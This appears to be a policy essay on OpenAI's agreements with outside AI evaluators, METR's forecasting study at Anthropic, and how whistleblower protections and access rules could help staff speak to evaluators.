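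OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The assessors will see some internal resources, such as source code and unfinished models. But thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* argues that this falls well short of the September pledge, because the projects are short, the assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI will also choose which staff Apollo can speak to.

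None of these announced projects is a forecast of the next model's capabilities. The closest example is METR's separate 11-week investigation at Anthropic, which ended in October. Anthropic showed METR its forecasts of future models' results as well as current data, according to METR's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the findings. METR then said that it saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but that it had changed its mind several times about possible obstacles and was not confident.

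The investigation is good evidence that inside access can change a forecast. Thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A law could let officials read the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report without revealing it to competitors.

### Protecting staff who talk

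Outside evaluators learn much less from inside access if employees are afraid to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called breaches of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones.

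Whistleblower protection would help each of these methods differently. With AI evaluators, an employee could report that the company had left a set of test results out of the files. In an interview, she could give a higher estimate than her manager's without risking her job. If the company ran a prediction market, she could reveal that managers had told staff how to trade. She could also tell embedded evaluators which documents to ask for, since they may not be able to work that out themselves.

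California's SB 53 mainly protects reports of serious danger or lawbreaking, so a casual conversation with METR might not be protected. An honest opinion that a future model has a 60 per cent chance of crossing a threshold might not be protected either, since it doesn't imply that anyone has broken the law. A rule on outside access could protect staff more simply by forbidding retaliation against anyone who truthfully answers an authorized evaluator's questions. It could also require private interviews, which METR has asked developers to allow, and let the evaluator choose whom to interview.

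Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows why an evaluator's right to use employees' answers also matters. Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having one employee's mistake published, but there may be no document that could confirm an employee's forecast. If Apollo could pass such a forecast to a regulator in confidence, officials would at least know when someone close to the work expected a much more dangerous model than the company had described.
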